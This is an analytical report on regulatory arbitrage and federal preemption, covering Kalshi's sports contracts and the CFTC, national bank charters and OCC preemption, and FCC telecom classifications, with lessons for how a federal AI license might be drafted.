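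Nelson also thought it implausible that Congress had handed a national gambling business to a derivatives agency through a Wall Street reform bill. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sports in 2024, and 39 states had signed a brief supporting Nevada. The timing supports this argument, because when Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010, another federal statute still barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Supreme Court struck down that statute in 2018. It would have been odd for Congress to open a national market for such bets while stopping states from allowing them.

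The opinion is weakest on hedging, which means using a contract to offset an existing risk. The judges accepted Nevada's argument that sports contracts create new risks for ordinary people, whereas swaps reduce existing ones. But the definition of a swap also covers weather and emissions contracts, and the judges say little about why those differ from sports contracts. A farmer can use a rainfall contract to insure against a dry summer. In principle, a hotel next to a stadium could buy a contract that pays if the home team misses the playoffs. Perhaps few of Kalshi's customers hedge this way, but many people who trade ordinary derivatives are speculating too.

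The Ninth Circuit's second reason for rejecting Kalshi's argument was that rule 40.11 still prohibited gaming contracts. Kalshi and the CFTC argued that Congress had left the decision on such contracts to the agency. The judges replied that the agency had already decided by adopting the ban. Judge Lee agreed with most of the opinion but was less sure about the statute, which seemed to him to let the CFTC choose whether to allow gaming contracts. He didn't need to resolve this while the ban was in force.

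Self-certification let Kalshi start trading within a day, but it also undermined one of its arguments in court. Kalshi argued that Nevada was in effect challenging a CFTC decision and so had to use the special procedure for such challenges. The judges found that the CFTC had made no decision to challenge, because Kalshi had certified the contracts itself.

On September 25, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio and Tennessee in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), after one trial judge had refused to block Ohio's law and another had blocked Tennessee's. The court held that Kalshi had not shown its contracts to be swaps, and that even if they are, federal law does not displace the two states' gambling laws, either expressly or by implication. This is the most damaging of the rulings for Kalshi, because winning on the definition of a swap would not be enough to reverse it.

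The Fourth Circuit ruled for Maryland by two votes to one on November 17, and each judge wrote separately. Judge Gregory thought Congress had not clearly taken away the states' power over gambling. He wrote, as Raymond quotes, that "Congress knows how to displace traditional state police powers" when it wants to. Judge Thacker's reason, according to AiSeek, was that sports contracts are not swaps. Judge Benjamin dissented because she thought the contracts were swaps and therefore a federal matter.

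| Court and state | Are sports contracts swaps? | If they are, does federal law displace state gambling law? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, New Jersey | Yes | Yes | Kalshi, 2–1 |
| Ninth Circuit, Nevada | No | Yes | Nevada, 3–0 |
| Sixth Circuit, Ohio and Tennessee | Not shown | No | The states |
| Fourth Circuit, Maryland | No shared answer | No shared answer | Maryland, 2–1 |

Kalshi said the Maryland decision showed that its opponents have no "unified coherent legal argument". The legal director of Better Markets, a group that had filed a brief for Maryland, said the majority judges disagreed only about which of Kalshi's arguments was weakest, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog praises 4th Circuit ruling against Kalshi on Maryland gambling law* (2026). Kalshi is right that the states' arguments differ, and the difference matters because Congress or the CFTC might fix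 one problem and leave the other. But the difference doesn't help Kalshi win a case, since two judges can reject its claim for different reasons.

### The CFTC takes Kalshi's side

The CFTC once took a stricter view of sports contracts. Before the change of administration in 2025, it proposed a definition of gaming that included "the outcome of a game in which one or more athletes compete". Two Republican commissioners dissented, according to *Elections Betting Pays Off, For Now*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's account of the election dispute. Under President Trump, the agency has argued that sports contracts do not involve gaming and that states may not regulate them.

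The CFTC first made this argument in lawsuits to which it was not a party. It told the Ninth Circuit in Crypto.com's case that a ruling for Nevada would restore "precisely the regulatory fragmentation Congress deliberately displaced", according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued by Nevada After Ninth Circuit Clears the Way*. The federal government later began suing states itself. On May 5, 2026, it won an order against Arizona, which *Where The Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands* (ElHachem, 2026) identifies as the first relief it had obtained in its own name. But Arizona is in the Ninth Circuit, so the August ruling for Nevada probably leaves that order with little support. The CFTC sued Utah in October and has also sued Louisiana.

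The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026) reported that in November the agency was also pushing the exchanges to ease their geographic restrictions. An exchange that shuts out customers in hostile states reduces its legal risk there but weakens its claim to run a single national market. Kalshi had argued in the Maryland case that federal law requires it to give traders impartial access, so it could not obey a state rule that only people in Maryland may bet. The Ninth Circuit rejected Kalshi's argument that it could not comply with both federal and Nevada law.

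The CFTC has also tried to change the rules the courts were interpreting. In October 2026 it adopted a rule excluding licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed to write event contracts into the definition. On December 4 it issued a final rule on how it reviews whether event contracts are in the public interest.

The sportsbook exclusion addresses the objection about Caesars, because if a licensed sportsbook's bets are not swaps, its customers no longer break federal law under Kalshi's reading. But the same wager on the same game would then be a swap or not depending on which license the seller held, which would make the choice of regulator part of the legal definition. The Ninth Circuit had already observed that Congress excluded contracts with certain parties, such as Federal Reserve banks, but did not mention casinos or sportsbooks.

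The December rule affects the court's other reason, the ban on gaming contracts. The judges wrote that the ban would control until the CFTC amended it as proposed. Once the agency replaces the ban with case-by-case review, Kalshi can argue that this part of the August decision no longer applies, and Judge Lee would have to address the question he put off. The ruling that sports contracts are not swaps would still stand.

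### Whether an agency can settle the category

For forty years, courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The Ninth Circuit cited *Loper Bright* when it refused to defer to the CFTC on the meaning of gaming. An agency's brief supporting a company can still persuade a judge, but the judge is free to ignore it.

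A formal rule may have more force than a brief. Under *Loper Bright*, when Congress gives an agency the power to define a term, courts ask whether the agency stayed within that power. The Third Circuit pointed to such a provision, in which Congress told the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, to "further define" swaps. This is the CFTC's best argument, but Congress gave the power to the two agencies jointly, so the CFTC cannot use it alone. And to define a term further is to fill in its details, which doesn't obviously include adding something the statute leaves out.

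The agencies' use of this power in 2012 fits the narrower reading. They excluded some consumer transactions and said they would not treat traditional insurance products as swaps. An exclusion for sportsbooks looks similar, but writing event contracts into the definition expands it if, as the Ninth Circuit thinks, the statute doesn't cover sports bets. The court also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim very large powers. Nelson wrote that nobody had suggested the CFTC was a national gambling regulator until more than a decade after Dodd-Frank.

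The judges illustrated the danger with life insurance. Suppose Kalshi self-certified a contract that paid a customer when a particular person died, and the CFTC did nothing. The judges did not believe that all fifty states would then lose the power to regulate it. Kalshi could reply that the agencies have already said insurance is not a swap, while the CFTC now says that sports contracts are. But then the states' power over a subject they have traditionally regulated would depend on the views of whoever runs the CFTC, which has changed its view of sports contracts within about two years.

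The effect of an agency rule would therefore vary by circuit. In the Ninth Circuit, a valid rule that classified sports contracts as swaps could win the case for Kalshi, because the judges agreed that states cannot regulate swaps on a designated exchange. The rule would change nothing in the Sixth Circuit, where the judges held that state gambling law applies even to swaps. Only the Supreme Court or Congress can resolve that disagreement.

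### The Utah charges and the Supreme Court

In late October 2026, Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies. The CFTC had sued Utah a day earlier to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company, according to Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. Kalshi's investors may be willing to risk a fine if its legal theory fails, but the founders of a company worth $40 billion may be much less willing to risk prison. A state can therefore use criminal charges to discourage companies from switching legal categories, even when it has little hope of collecting more money.

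Kalshi also faces different law in different states. New Jersey cannot enforce its gambling laws against the company's sports contracts for now, while Nevada, Maryland, Ohio and Tennessee can. Nevada has sued the company, and Kalshi has warned that a proposed order in New York could shut its exchange down. Kalshi chose a federal category hoping to answer only to the CFTC, but so far it is also involved in a growing number of lawsuits with states.

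The Supreme Court can end this disagreement if it takes a case. By early November it had three petitions for review from two of the appeals, including Nos. 26-299 and 26-344, and New Jersey is among the petitioners. Vladeck, a law professor who writes about the Court, expects it to step in, perhaps during the term that began in October 2026. If it doesn't take a case in time for that term, a decision may not come until the summer of 2028, more than three years after Kalshi's first sports contract.

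It is hard to predict how the Court would rule. Kalshi can cite a statute that grants "exclusive jurisdiction", while the military contractor in *Hencely* had no statute to cite, and the definition of a swap is broad. But the present Court is skeptical of agencies that claim to find large powers in old statutes. Kalshi would have to persuade it that a law passed to control Wall Street also removed the states' authority over sports betting, even though nobody noticed this for over a decade.

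### What an AI company could copy

An AI developer that objects to a state's reporting rule can't yet follow Kalshi's route. Kalshi relied on a federal statute that gives an agency exclusive jurisdiction over a category of contracts, and it had that agency's approval to run an exchange. No federal statute gives an agency such jurisdiction over advanced AI models, and no federal agency licenses the companies that build them.

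*The Alchemy Opinion*, a Substack essay about the Third Circuit's ruling, predicts that the ruling will reshape the strategy of every company that builds products under federal jurisdiction, "from stablecoins to perps markets to AI". The prediction is overstated for AI, since the essay's advice is for companies with a path to a federal license. It has also become less convincing for exchanges, because the next three appeals courts ruled for the states.

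The comparison would be much closer if Congress gave a federal agency exclusive jurisdiction over a category of "advanced AI systems" and let developers enter it by certifying their own compliance. A developer could file its certificate one day and tell every state the next that state testing and reporting rules no longer applied to it. If the agency never reviewed the certificate, nobody would have checked the model, and the states would have to spend years in court to find out whether their laws still applied.

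Congress could avoid much of this trouble with more careful wording. It could make preemption depend on an agency decision, so that a company's own certificate would not displace state law before the agency had reviewed it. It could also specify which state laws it means to displace. Congress did this elsewhere in the Commodity Exchange Act, providing that the Act will "supersede and preempt" state gaming laws for certain other transactions. For swaps, Congress wrote only that the CFTC's jurisdiction was "exclusive", and appeals courts disagree about whether that word displaces a state's gambling law.

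## Banking: choosing a national or a state charter

A bank can apply for a federal charter, whereas Kalshi has to persuade courts that it belongs in the federal category it chose. Since the Civil War, American banks have been able to choose between a state charter and a national charter, a federal license supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury. Both kinds of bank take deposits and make loans in much the same way, but a national bank is exempt from some state laws that a state bank must obey. Banking therefore has a long record of how such exemptions work in practice, and economists have measured some of the effects.

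### What the charter decides

A national bank answers mainly to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A state bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A third charter, for federal savings associations or "thrifts", began as a license for home lenders.

The National Bank Act lists some of a national bank's powers, such as making mortgage loans, and also grants whatever "incidental powers" the business of banking requires. National banks must follow federal consumer law and ordinary state law on contracts, property and debt collection. Most disputes are about state laws aimed at banking itself, such as limits on fees or loan terms.

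### How a bank exports its interest rate

In the 1970s the First National Bank of Omaha, a national bank in Nebraska, offered credit cards to people in Minnesota at an interest rate that Nebraska allowed and Minnesota did not. Marquette, a Minneapolis bank competing for the same customers, sued to stop it. The National Bank Act lets a national bank charge the interest allowed by the state where it is "located". In *Marquette Nat. Bank v. First of Omaha Svc. Corp* (1978), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Omaha bank was located in Nebraska, wherever its cardholders lived. The justices accepted that this would weaken state limits on interest and left the problem to Congress.

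Minnesota capped card interest at 12% but allowed an annual fee of up to $15. Nebraska allowed 18% on the first $1,000 or so and 12% above that. Suppose a customer in Minneapolis owes $900 for a year, ignoring compounding:

| Lender | Interest | Annual fee | Most it can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank located in Minnesota | 12% of $900 = $108 | $15 | $123 |
| National bank located in Nebraska | 18% of $900 = $162 | None | $162 |

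The Nebraska bank can collect $39 more from the same person for the same loan. The two rules let a bank collect the same amount when 0.18B = 0.12B + 15, which is at a balance B of $250. The Nebraska rule lets it collect more on any larger balance.

Marquette was a national bank too, so a federal charter alone did not exempt a bank from Minnesota's interest-rate cap. The bank also had to be based in a state with a higher cap. The *Marquette* decision in effect made the cap depend on where the lender is rather than where its customers live, so a lender could change its cap by moving to another state.

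Citibank soon moved its credit card business out of New York, which limited card interest to 18% on the first $500 of a balance and 12% on the rest. A $1,000 balance could therefore earn at most $150 a year, or 15%. At times in 1980 and 1981, banks paid more than 15% for the money they lent, so such an account lost money even if the customer never defaulted. South Dakota had just abolished its cap. Federal law at the time kept a bank's parent company from opening a bank in another state without that state's invitation, so South Dakota's legislature passed a law inviting Citibank, which moved its card business to Sioux Falls in 1981. Delaware passed a similar law that year to attract other card issuers.

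State banks complained that the ruling favored their national competitors, and in 1980 Congress gave federally insured state banks the same right to export interest rates. Within two years of the ruling, the exemption covered nearly every bank. Customers outside a bank's home state lost the protection of their own state's cap, though some people whom banks would have refused at 12% interest could now get a credit card.

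### The 2004 rules and the banks that switched

North Carolina passed a law against predatory mortgage lending in 1999, and other states followed. These laws typically restricted high fees and penalties for paying off a loan early. In January 2004 the OCC issued a rule that freed national banks from state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their lending. The Second Circuit's *Cantero v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026) quotes the agency's position that national banks could make real estate loans "without regard to state law limitations". A companion rule barred state officials from examining national banks or enforcing most state law against them, although in 2009 the Supreme Court restored some of the states' power to sue.

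The OCC replaced the state laws with a rule against loans based mainly on what the bank could recover by foreclosing, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. The rule covered the worst abuse but left out many of the specific limits in state law. The agency argued that national banks were rarely the predatory lenders and needed one set of rules for a national business.

Several large banks changed charters around this time. In 2004, HSBC's American bank and JPMorgan Chase's main bank both gave up New York charters for national ones, taking hundreds of billions of dollars in assets out of the state's supervision. The timing fits the theory that they wanted the exemption but doesn't prove it. JPMorgan was merging with Bank One, which already had a national charter, and a bank with branches in many states has other reasons to prefer a single supervisor.

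A mortgage lender could also get the exemption from state supervision without becoming a bank, if a national bank bought it. Wachovia Mortgage, a North Carolina corporation, made home loans in Michigan under a state registration. In 2003 it became a subsidiary of Wachovia Bank, a national bank, and gave up the registration. Michigan's regulator, Linda Watters, said the company could no longer lend there. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for Wachovia, reasoning that a national bank may do its mortgage lending through a subsidiary and that state licensing and inspection would burden that power just as much as if the bank made the loans itself. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that the subsidiary was an ordinary state corporation and that Congress had never exempted such companies.

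### Supervisors paid by the banks they supervise

The OCC gets most of its budget from fees on the banks it supervises, and larger banks pay more. State banking departments charge fees too, but a state bank usually pays less overall because the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not bill it for their examinations. The OCC therefore has to give banks a reason to pay more. John D. Hawke Jr., who headed the agency until 2004, called exemption from state law an advantage of the national charter and said he was "not the least bit ashamed to promote it".

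The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised federal thrifts, depended even more on a few large payers. Washington Mutual supplied between 12% and 15% of the agency's revenue in the years before the thrift failed in 2008. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, converted its national bank to a thrift, which moved the bank from the OCC to the OTS. Journalists later reported that OTS officials had courted the company and promised less confrontational supervision. The thrift charter also came with a broader exemption from state law, since the OTS claimed that federal law occupied the whole field of thrift lending.

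Countrywide is good evidence that a supervisor competed for a customer, but weak evidence that the switch caused the company's losses. At most, the new supervisor failed to fix a problem that the old ones had allowed to grow. Countrywide had made most of its worst loans before it switched in March 2007, many of them through a mortgage company outside the bank, and by January 2008 it had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America.

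### What four studies measured

Anecdotes like this one cannot separate the effect of a charter from everything else that happened in the housing boom. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar tried to do so in *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019), using the OCC's 2004 rule as a natural experiment. The rule freed national banks from state predatory-lending laws, but it did nothing for lenders outside the OCC's supervision and made little difference in states without such laws. The economists could therefore compare national banks with other lenders, before and after the rule, in both groups of states. Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the share of new mortgages with a prepayment penalty changed as follows:

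| | National banks | Other lenders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with a predatory-lending law | +12 points | +5 points | 7 points |
| States without one | +7 points | +5 points | 2 points |

National banks were apparently becoming riskier for some other reason, which accounts for 2 points everywhere. The remaining 5 points are the estimated effect of the exemption.

National banks made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties once they were free of state limits. Exempting some firms can also change how others behave. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, lenders that still had to obey state law offered more loans with risky features that the law didn't restrict, such as letting borrowers put off repaying the principal.

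Di Maggio and Kermani estimated the effect on lending volume in a companion paper, *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017). Within states that had predatory-lending laws, they compared the tenth of counties where national banks were most prominent with the tenth where they were least prominent, and attributed about 11% more lending a year to the exemption. House prices rose faster in the more exposed counties and later fell harder. Both papers measure differences between places and lenders, which exclude anything that affected all lenders equally, so they don't show how large the national boom would have been without the OCC's rule.

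Ding, Quercia, Reid and White (2012) studied defaults, which are closer to the harm the state laws were meant to prevent. They compared loans from national banks with loans from lenders still bound by state law, before and after 2004, and found that the exempt banks' loans became relatively more likely to default, by an amount that depended on the type of loan. Part of this change may reflect risky borrowers moving from other lenders to national banks after 2004, which would raise national banks' default rates even if the total number of bad loans stayed the same. The 11% increase in lending makes it unlikely that this movement explains the whole change, but the default comparison alone can't rule that out.

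Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi's *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) compares how state and federal examiners rate the same banks. Many state-chartered banks alternate between the two, often every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule the bank doesn't choose. The study covers roughly fifteen years of these examinations, starting in 1996. Since the bank and the written rules stayed the same, differences in ratings probably came from the examiner. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. More banks failed where the gap between federal and state examiners was larger.

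This is the most convincing of the four designs, because the rotation was set in advance. Its finding that state supervisors were more lenient complicates the usual account of 2004. The study found that state examiners gave more weight to local economic conditions and, to some extent, had fewer resources. It found no support for the theory that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. But the federal examiners came from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, and the sample contained no national banks, so the study cannot show whether the OCC was strict or lenient.

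### Was preemption a major cause of the 2008 crisis?

Defenders of the OCC reply that preemption was at most a minor cause of the financial crisis. By the agency's count, national banks and their subsidiaries made only about a tenth of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) in 2006. Independent mortgage companies, which states licensed and were free to regulate, made a large share of the rest. House prices also boomed and crashed in places without predatory-lending laws, where preemption made little difference.

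The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, gave much higher figures for the same year: about 32% of subprime loans, 40% of "Alt-A" loans (those with thin documentation of income, for example) and 51% of loans that let borrowers postpone repaying principal. Its figures are higher mainly because they include federal thrifts, which had their own exemption. They are the better measure of how much risky lending federal charters shielded from state law, but they don't show that state law would have stopped those loans. The defenders are probably right that there would have been a crisis without the 2004 rule, but the studies suggest the rule made lending riskier where state law had been restraining it.

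### Congress narrows the exemption

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and ended the protection that *Watters* had given to subsidiaries. The act also made it harder for banks to escape serious enforcement orders by converting to another charter.

Congress kept preemption for national banks themselves but narrowed the test. Federal law displaces a state consumer finance law "only if" the state law discriminates against national banks, "prevents or significantly interferes with" a national bank's exercise of its powers, or conflicts with another federal statute. The Act disclaims field preemption. The OCC must decide preemption case by case, with substantial evidence on the record, and courts defer to its view only as far as they find its reasoning persuasive. Congress preserved *Marquette*, so banks can still export interest rates.

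The Supreme Court explained the test in *Cantero v. Bank of America, N. A.* (2024). Mortgage lenders often require borrowers to pay money into an escrow account, from which the bank pays property taxes and insurance. A New York law requires banks to pay at least 2% interest on escrow balances, or $80 a year on an average balance of $4,000. Bank of America paid no interest and told its customers that federal law overrode the requirement. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had agreed with the bank, reasoning that states may not control a federal banking power, however small the effect.

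Justice Kavanaugh's opinion for a unanimous Court rejected that theory because it would displace nearly every state law that regulates national banks. Judges instead have to make a "practical assessment" of how much a law interferes, by comparing it with laws in earlier cases:

| State law | Displaced? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Florida barred most banks from selling insurance | Yes | Federal law let national banks sell it in small towns |
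| New York barred most banks from using the word "savings" in advertisements | Yes | Banks could still take savings deposits, but could not advertise them in the usual words |
| California claimed dormant deposits without proof that their owners had abandoned them | Yes | Customers might hesitate to deposit money |
| Kentucky claimed abandoned deposits | No | A bank that takes deposits must pay whoever is entitled to them |
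| Massachusetts applied a general law on property transfers to banks too | No | Everyone in the state had to obey it |

The Court did not decide where New York's law belonged in this list. A minimum interest rate adds a cost, as many laws that survive preemption do, but it also targets a specific banking product, like several laws that were preempted. The Court's method is consistent with Dodd-Frank's compromise but gives banks little certainty.

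Lower courts have divided accordingly. In 2025 the federal appeals courts in Boston and San Francisco ruled for borrowers in similar cases. On May 5, 2026, the Second Circuit again ruled for Bank of America, two to one. Judge Park reasoned that New York's law is more like Florida's insurance ban than a general contract law because it targets mortgage lenders and limits their power to set escrow terms. He compared its effect on efficient lending to that of the advertising ban. The comparison seems strained, because a bank that pays 2% interest can still offer the account and advertise it freely.

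### How the OCC widened it again

For more than a decade after Dodd-Frank, the OCC mostly left preemption disputes to the courts, according to Mondaq's *OCC Preemption Decision and Final Rule Regarding Mortgage Escrow Account State Laws*. On May 15, 2026, the OCC issued two rules. One defined a national bank's powers to include deciding whether to pay interest on escrow accounts. The other, *Preemption Determination* (2026), concluded that federal law preempts New York's interest requirement and similar laws in thirteen other jurisdictions, including Guam.

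The first rule makes the second much easier to defend. A 2% minimum interest rate may interfere only modestly with a bank's power to offer escrow accounts, but it directly contradicts a power to decide whether to pay interest at all. Dodd-Frank tightened the test for interference but did not stop the OCC from describing the power more broadly. The OCC also changed its wording after banks and others commented. The proposal covered state laws that "eliminate" a bank's flexibility, while the final rule covers laws that "restrict" it, a word that fits almost any regulation.

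The OCC denied that this amounts to field preemption, since it had looked at one kind of law and applied the Supreme Court's test. It said a bank need not show any financial harm, because whether a law was preempted would then depend on the size of the bank and the state of the economy. It also said it had not relied on studies or data and did not need to. That is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement of substantial evidence, though the OCC maintains that preemption is fundamentally a question of law. One commenter did offer evidence that mortgage origination fees fell after Iowa repealed a similar requirement, which suggested that borrowers had been paying for most of their own interest through higher fees. If the same is true elsewhere, New York's law helps borrowers less than it appears to. That would be a reason for New York to repeal the law, but it wouldn't show that the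 law significantly interferes with banking.

Another federal statute supports the states' position. It requires lenders to pay whatever interest "applicable" state or federal law prescribes on mandatory escrow accounts for certain mortgages. Congress would be unlikely to point lenders to state interest rules if it thought those rules seriously hampered national banks. The OCC answers that the provision covers many kinds of lenders, so its reference to state law can apply to lenders other than national banks.

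The consequences of redefining a bank's powers are clearest in Illinois, where a state law prohibits interchange fees, which merchants' banks pay to cardholders' banks, on the tax and tip portions of a card payment. On a $100 meal with $10 in tax and a $20 tip, a 2% fee would fall from $2.60 to $2. In February 2026 federal judge Virginia Kendall upheld the fee limit, largely because Visa and Mastercard set these fees and the OCC's regulation protected only fees that banks set themselves. In April, while the case was on appeal, the OCC rewrote the regulation to cover fees that a bank receives "directly or indirectly", including through payment networks. On May 8 the appeals court vacated the February judgment and sent the case back to the district court, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Seventh Circuit Hits Reset Button in Illinois Interchange Fee Litigation* (2026).

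On June 1 Judge Kendall blocked the fee limit for national banks, federal thrifts and many out-of-state banks. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Interchange Fee Litigation Takes Important Turn* (2026) notes that she did not call her earlier reasoning wrong. She was skeptical of a separate OCC order declaring the Illinois law preempted, and she questioned the agency's use of emergency procedures. But nobody had challenged the new regulation in that case, so she applied it. She also extended the injunction to the card networks, which have no bank charter, because protecting only the banks would not have worked while the state could still punish the networks for collecting the fees. Federal credit unions remained subject to the fee limit. Illinois lawmakers postponed the law to 2027, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

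An agency had thus changed the result of a lawsuit to which it was not a party. The OCC had done something similar in the 1990s, when it classified credit card late fees as "interest" while Citibank was defending itself in court. The Supreme Court deferred to that definition in 1996. After *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to agencies in this way, so a direct challenge to the 2026 rules has a better chance of succeeding than it would have had then.

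Ten states sued in Oregon over the escrow rules on August 11, according to Hinshaw's *Ten State Attorneys General Seek to Invalidate OCC Mortgage Escrow Rule* (2026). The OCC has asked the court to dismiss the case or move it. In October the Supreme Court asked for the Trump administration's views before deciding whether to hear the escrow cases again, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*. Those views may well differ from the government's last ones. In 2023 the Biden administration took a narrower view of preemption than the OCC had taken in 2021, according to bankregblog's *Biden Administration Embraces Narrower View of National Bank Act Preemption*.

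The American Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the OCC to use this authority whenever doing so would provide clarity, according to Bloomberg Law's *States, Consumers Blast OCC Push to Preempt Mortgage Escrow Laws*. Beyond lending and fees, the agency has asked California to exempt national banks from climate-disclosure rules and hinted that it might otherwise preempt the rules, according to Law360's *OCC Has 'Serious' Concerns On Calif. Climate-Disclosure Law*.

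In *The national bank charter is under assault across the country*, former Comptroller John Dugan (2026) treats the states as the aggressors and warns that the dual banking system could start to crumble if they succeed in limiting preemption. Milhorn (2026), in *The national bank charter is under assault?*, replies that the charter is healthy and that the OCC seems hostile to state regulation. Dugan has a point that a national bank facing fifty different fee rules would lose much of the benefit of its charter. But national banks operated under a narrower preemption test for more than a decade, and the system did not crumble. A charter that exempted national banks from any state law they found inconvenient would also leave state banks competing under heavier rules.

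### What a federal license should settle in advance

*Inconsistent Regulators* found federal supervision safer than state supervision for the banks it covered. The damage in 2004 came from replacing specific state limits with a much thinner federal rule. If Congress created a federal license that displaced state law, for AI developers or any other industry, the first thing to check would be whether a federal duty of similar strength replaced each state duty the license removed.

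Congress would also have to decide who defines what the license permits. Suppose a statute displaced state laws that "significantly interfere" with a licensed developer's right to release models. A state rule requiring an accident report within 15 days would probably survive, since a developer can release a model and still file a report. If the licensing agency could expand that right to include deciding what to disclose about the models, the rule would probably be displaced. Congress could prevent this by providing in the statute that the agency's definition of a licensed right has no effect on state law.

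The license should also state whether it covers subsidiaries and business partners. Congress had to undo *Watters* by statute, and sixteen years later card networks obtained protection through the banks they serve. A licensed AI developer could similarly protect a cloud company that runs its models or a startup it buys.

An agency that depends on its licensees' fees has an incentive to keep them. Congressional appropriations would weaken that incentive but expose the agency to political pressure over its budget. A fee on every developer, whether supervised by the federal government or a state, would fund the agency without rewarding it for attracting licensees. Dodd-Frank's limit on charter conversions is also worth copying, because a company already in trouble with one supervisor has the strongest reason to look for another.

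## Telecommunications: what happens when a federal agency gives up authority

The OCC has displaced state banking laws using powers that Congress gave it. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communication by wire and radio, tried to displace state internet laws while giving up most of its own power over internet providers. The providers had lobbied for lighter federal regulation and got it, but states could then impose some of the duties the FCC had dropped, because the FCC no longer had the authority to stop them.

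### Two categories for the same connection

Federal law defines a telecommunications service as one that offers the public, for a fee, the transmission of information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". An information service offers a capability for storing, transforming, retrieving or otherwise processing information "via telecommunications". A plain telephone call fits the first definition and a voicemail archive fits the second. Many products could fit either, because every information service sends data over a network and most networks do some processing.

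A telecommunications provider is a common carrier under Title II of the Communications Act. It must provide service on reasonable request, at just and reasonable prices and without unjust discrimination, although the FCC can "forbear" from applying duties it considers unnecessary. Title I, which covers information services, contains none of these duties. A company therefore usually prefers to have the same connection classified as an information service.

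Providers of information services lose some federal benefits. The federal statute on attaching wires to utility poles covers telecommunications and cable television but not information services, and one federal subsidy for low-income customers goes only through common carriers. Many large providers, however, already had pole rights through their telephone or television businesses.

### Internet telephony: the light category keeps a state out

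Vonage sells telephone service that runs over a customer's internet connection. In 2003 Minnesota's utilities commission ordered it to follow the state's rules for telephone companies, including getting a state certificate and filing its prices. According to *U.S. Court of Appeals Affirms FCC Order Preempting State Regulation* (Savage, Halm and Sloan, 2007), Vonage asked the FCC to override the state, arguing in part that it provided an information service.

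The FCC ruled for Vonage in 2004 on geographic grounds, without deciding which category the company belonged to. The Communications Act leaves calls within a state largely to that state and puts interstate calls under the FCC. A Vonage customer could take her adapter to Chicago and keep her Minneapolis number, so nobody could reliably tell which of her calls stayed inside Minnesota. Minnesota therefore could not regulate calls within the state without also regulating interstate ones. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld the order in 2007.

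This argument is weaker for a telephone service tied to the customer's home, like the one the cable company Charter sold. Courthouse News reported that, at a later hearing, Minnesota's lawyer argued that the FCC and the Eighth Circuit had already left such services open to state regulation. Charter needed a different argument, which it based on the definition of an information service.

Charter moved its internet telephone customers from one subsidiary to a new one, separating them from its regulated wholesale business. Judge Erickson wrote in *Charter Advanced Services (MN), LLC v. Lange* (2018) that the company did this "for the purpose of decreasing its state regulatory burden". When Minnesota objected, Charter sued. The Eighth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that the new subsidiary sold an information service and that Minnesota could not regulate it.

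The majority concluded that Charter was transforming information because a call can enter its network in one format and leave in another. A box in the customer's home converts her voice into the data packets that the internet uses. If she is calling someone on the traditional telephone network, equipment at the edge of Charter's network converts the packets into that network's format.

Judge Grasz pointed out in dissent that AT&T also sent calls over internet lines in the middle of its network, and the FCC had classified that as a telecommunications service. The only practical difference was that AT&T's first converter sat outside the customer's home and Charter's sat inside. Any telephone company could therefore escape the heavier rules by moving its first converter inside the customer's home. Once the whole telephone network had switched to internet technology, calls would need no conversion,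 and the same company would presumably become a telecommunications provider again.

He also thought the majority's reading contradicted itself. Telecommunications by definition leaves the user's information unchanged, and an information service works "via telecommunications". If the conversion doesn't change the call, Charter transforms nothing, and if it does, Charter isn't using telecommunications, so its product can't be an information service either. The majority never fully answered this. Its test also made the customer's legal protection depend on the location of equipment that makes no difference to her call.

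After classifying Charter's internet telephone service as an information service, the majority relied on a sentence from the 2007 Vonage decision to hold that Minnesota could not regulate it. The sentence said that any state regulation of an information service "conflicts with the federal policy of nonregulation". It was not necessary to the 2007 decision, which upheld the FCC's order on geographic grounds. The FCC filed a brief supporting Charter, but it had declined for more than a decade to classify internet telephony. So no statute or FCC order expressly barred Minnesota from regulating Charter.

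### Broadband changes category four times

The FCC has been less hesitant about classifying broadband, or high-speed internet access.

| Year | The FCC's classification | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Broadband over telephone lines is a telecommunications service | The FCC reversed itself in 2005 |
| 2002 | Cable broadband is an information service | The Supreme Court upheld this in 2005 |
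| 2015 | All broadband is a telecommunications service | The D.C. Circuit upheld this in 2016 |
| 2018 | All broadband is an information service | The D.C. Circuit upheld this in 2019 but struck down the FCC's ban on state rules |
| 2024 | All broadband is a telecommunications service | The Sixth Circuit struck this down in 2025 |

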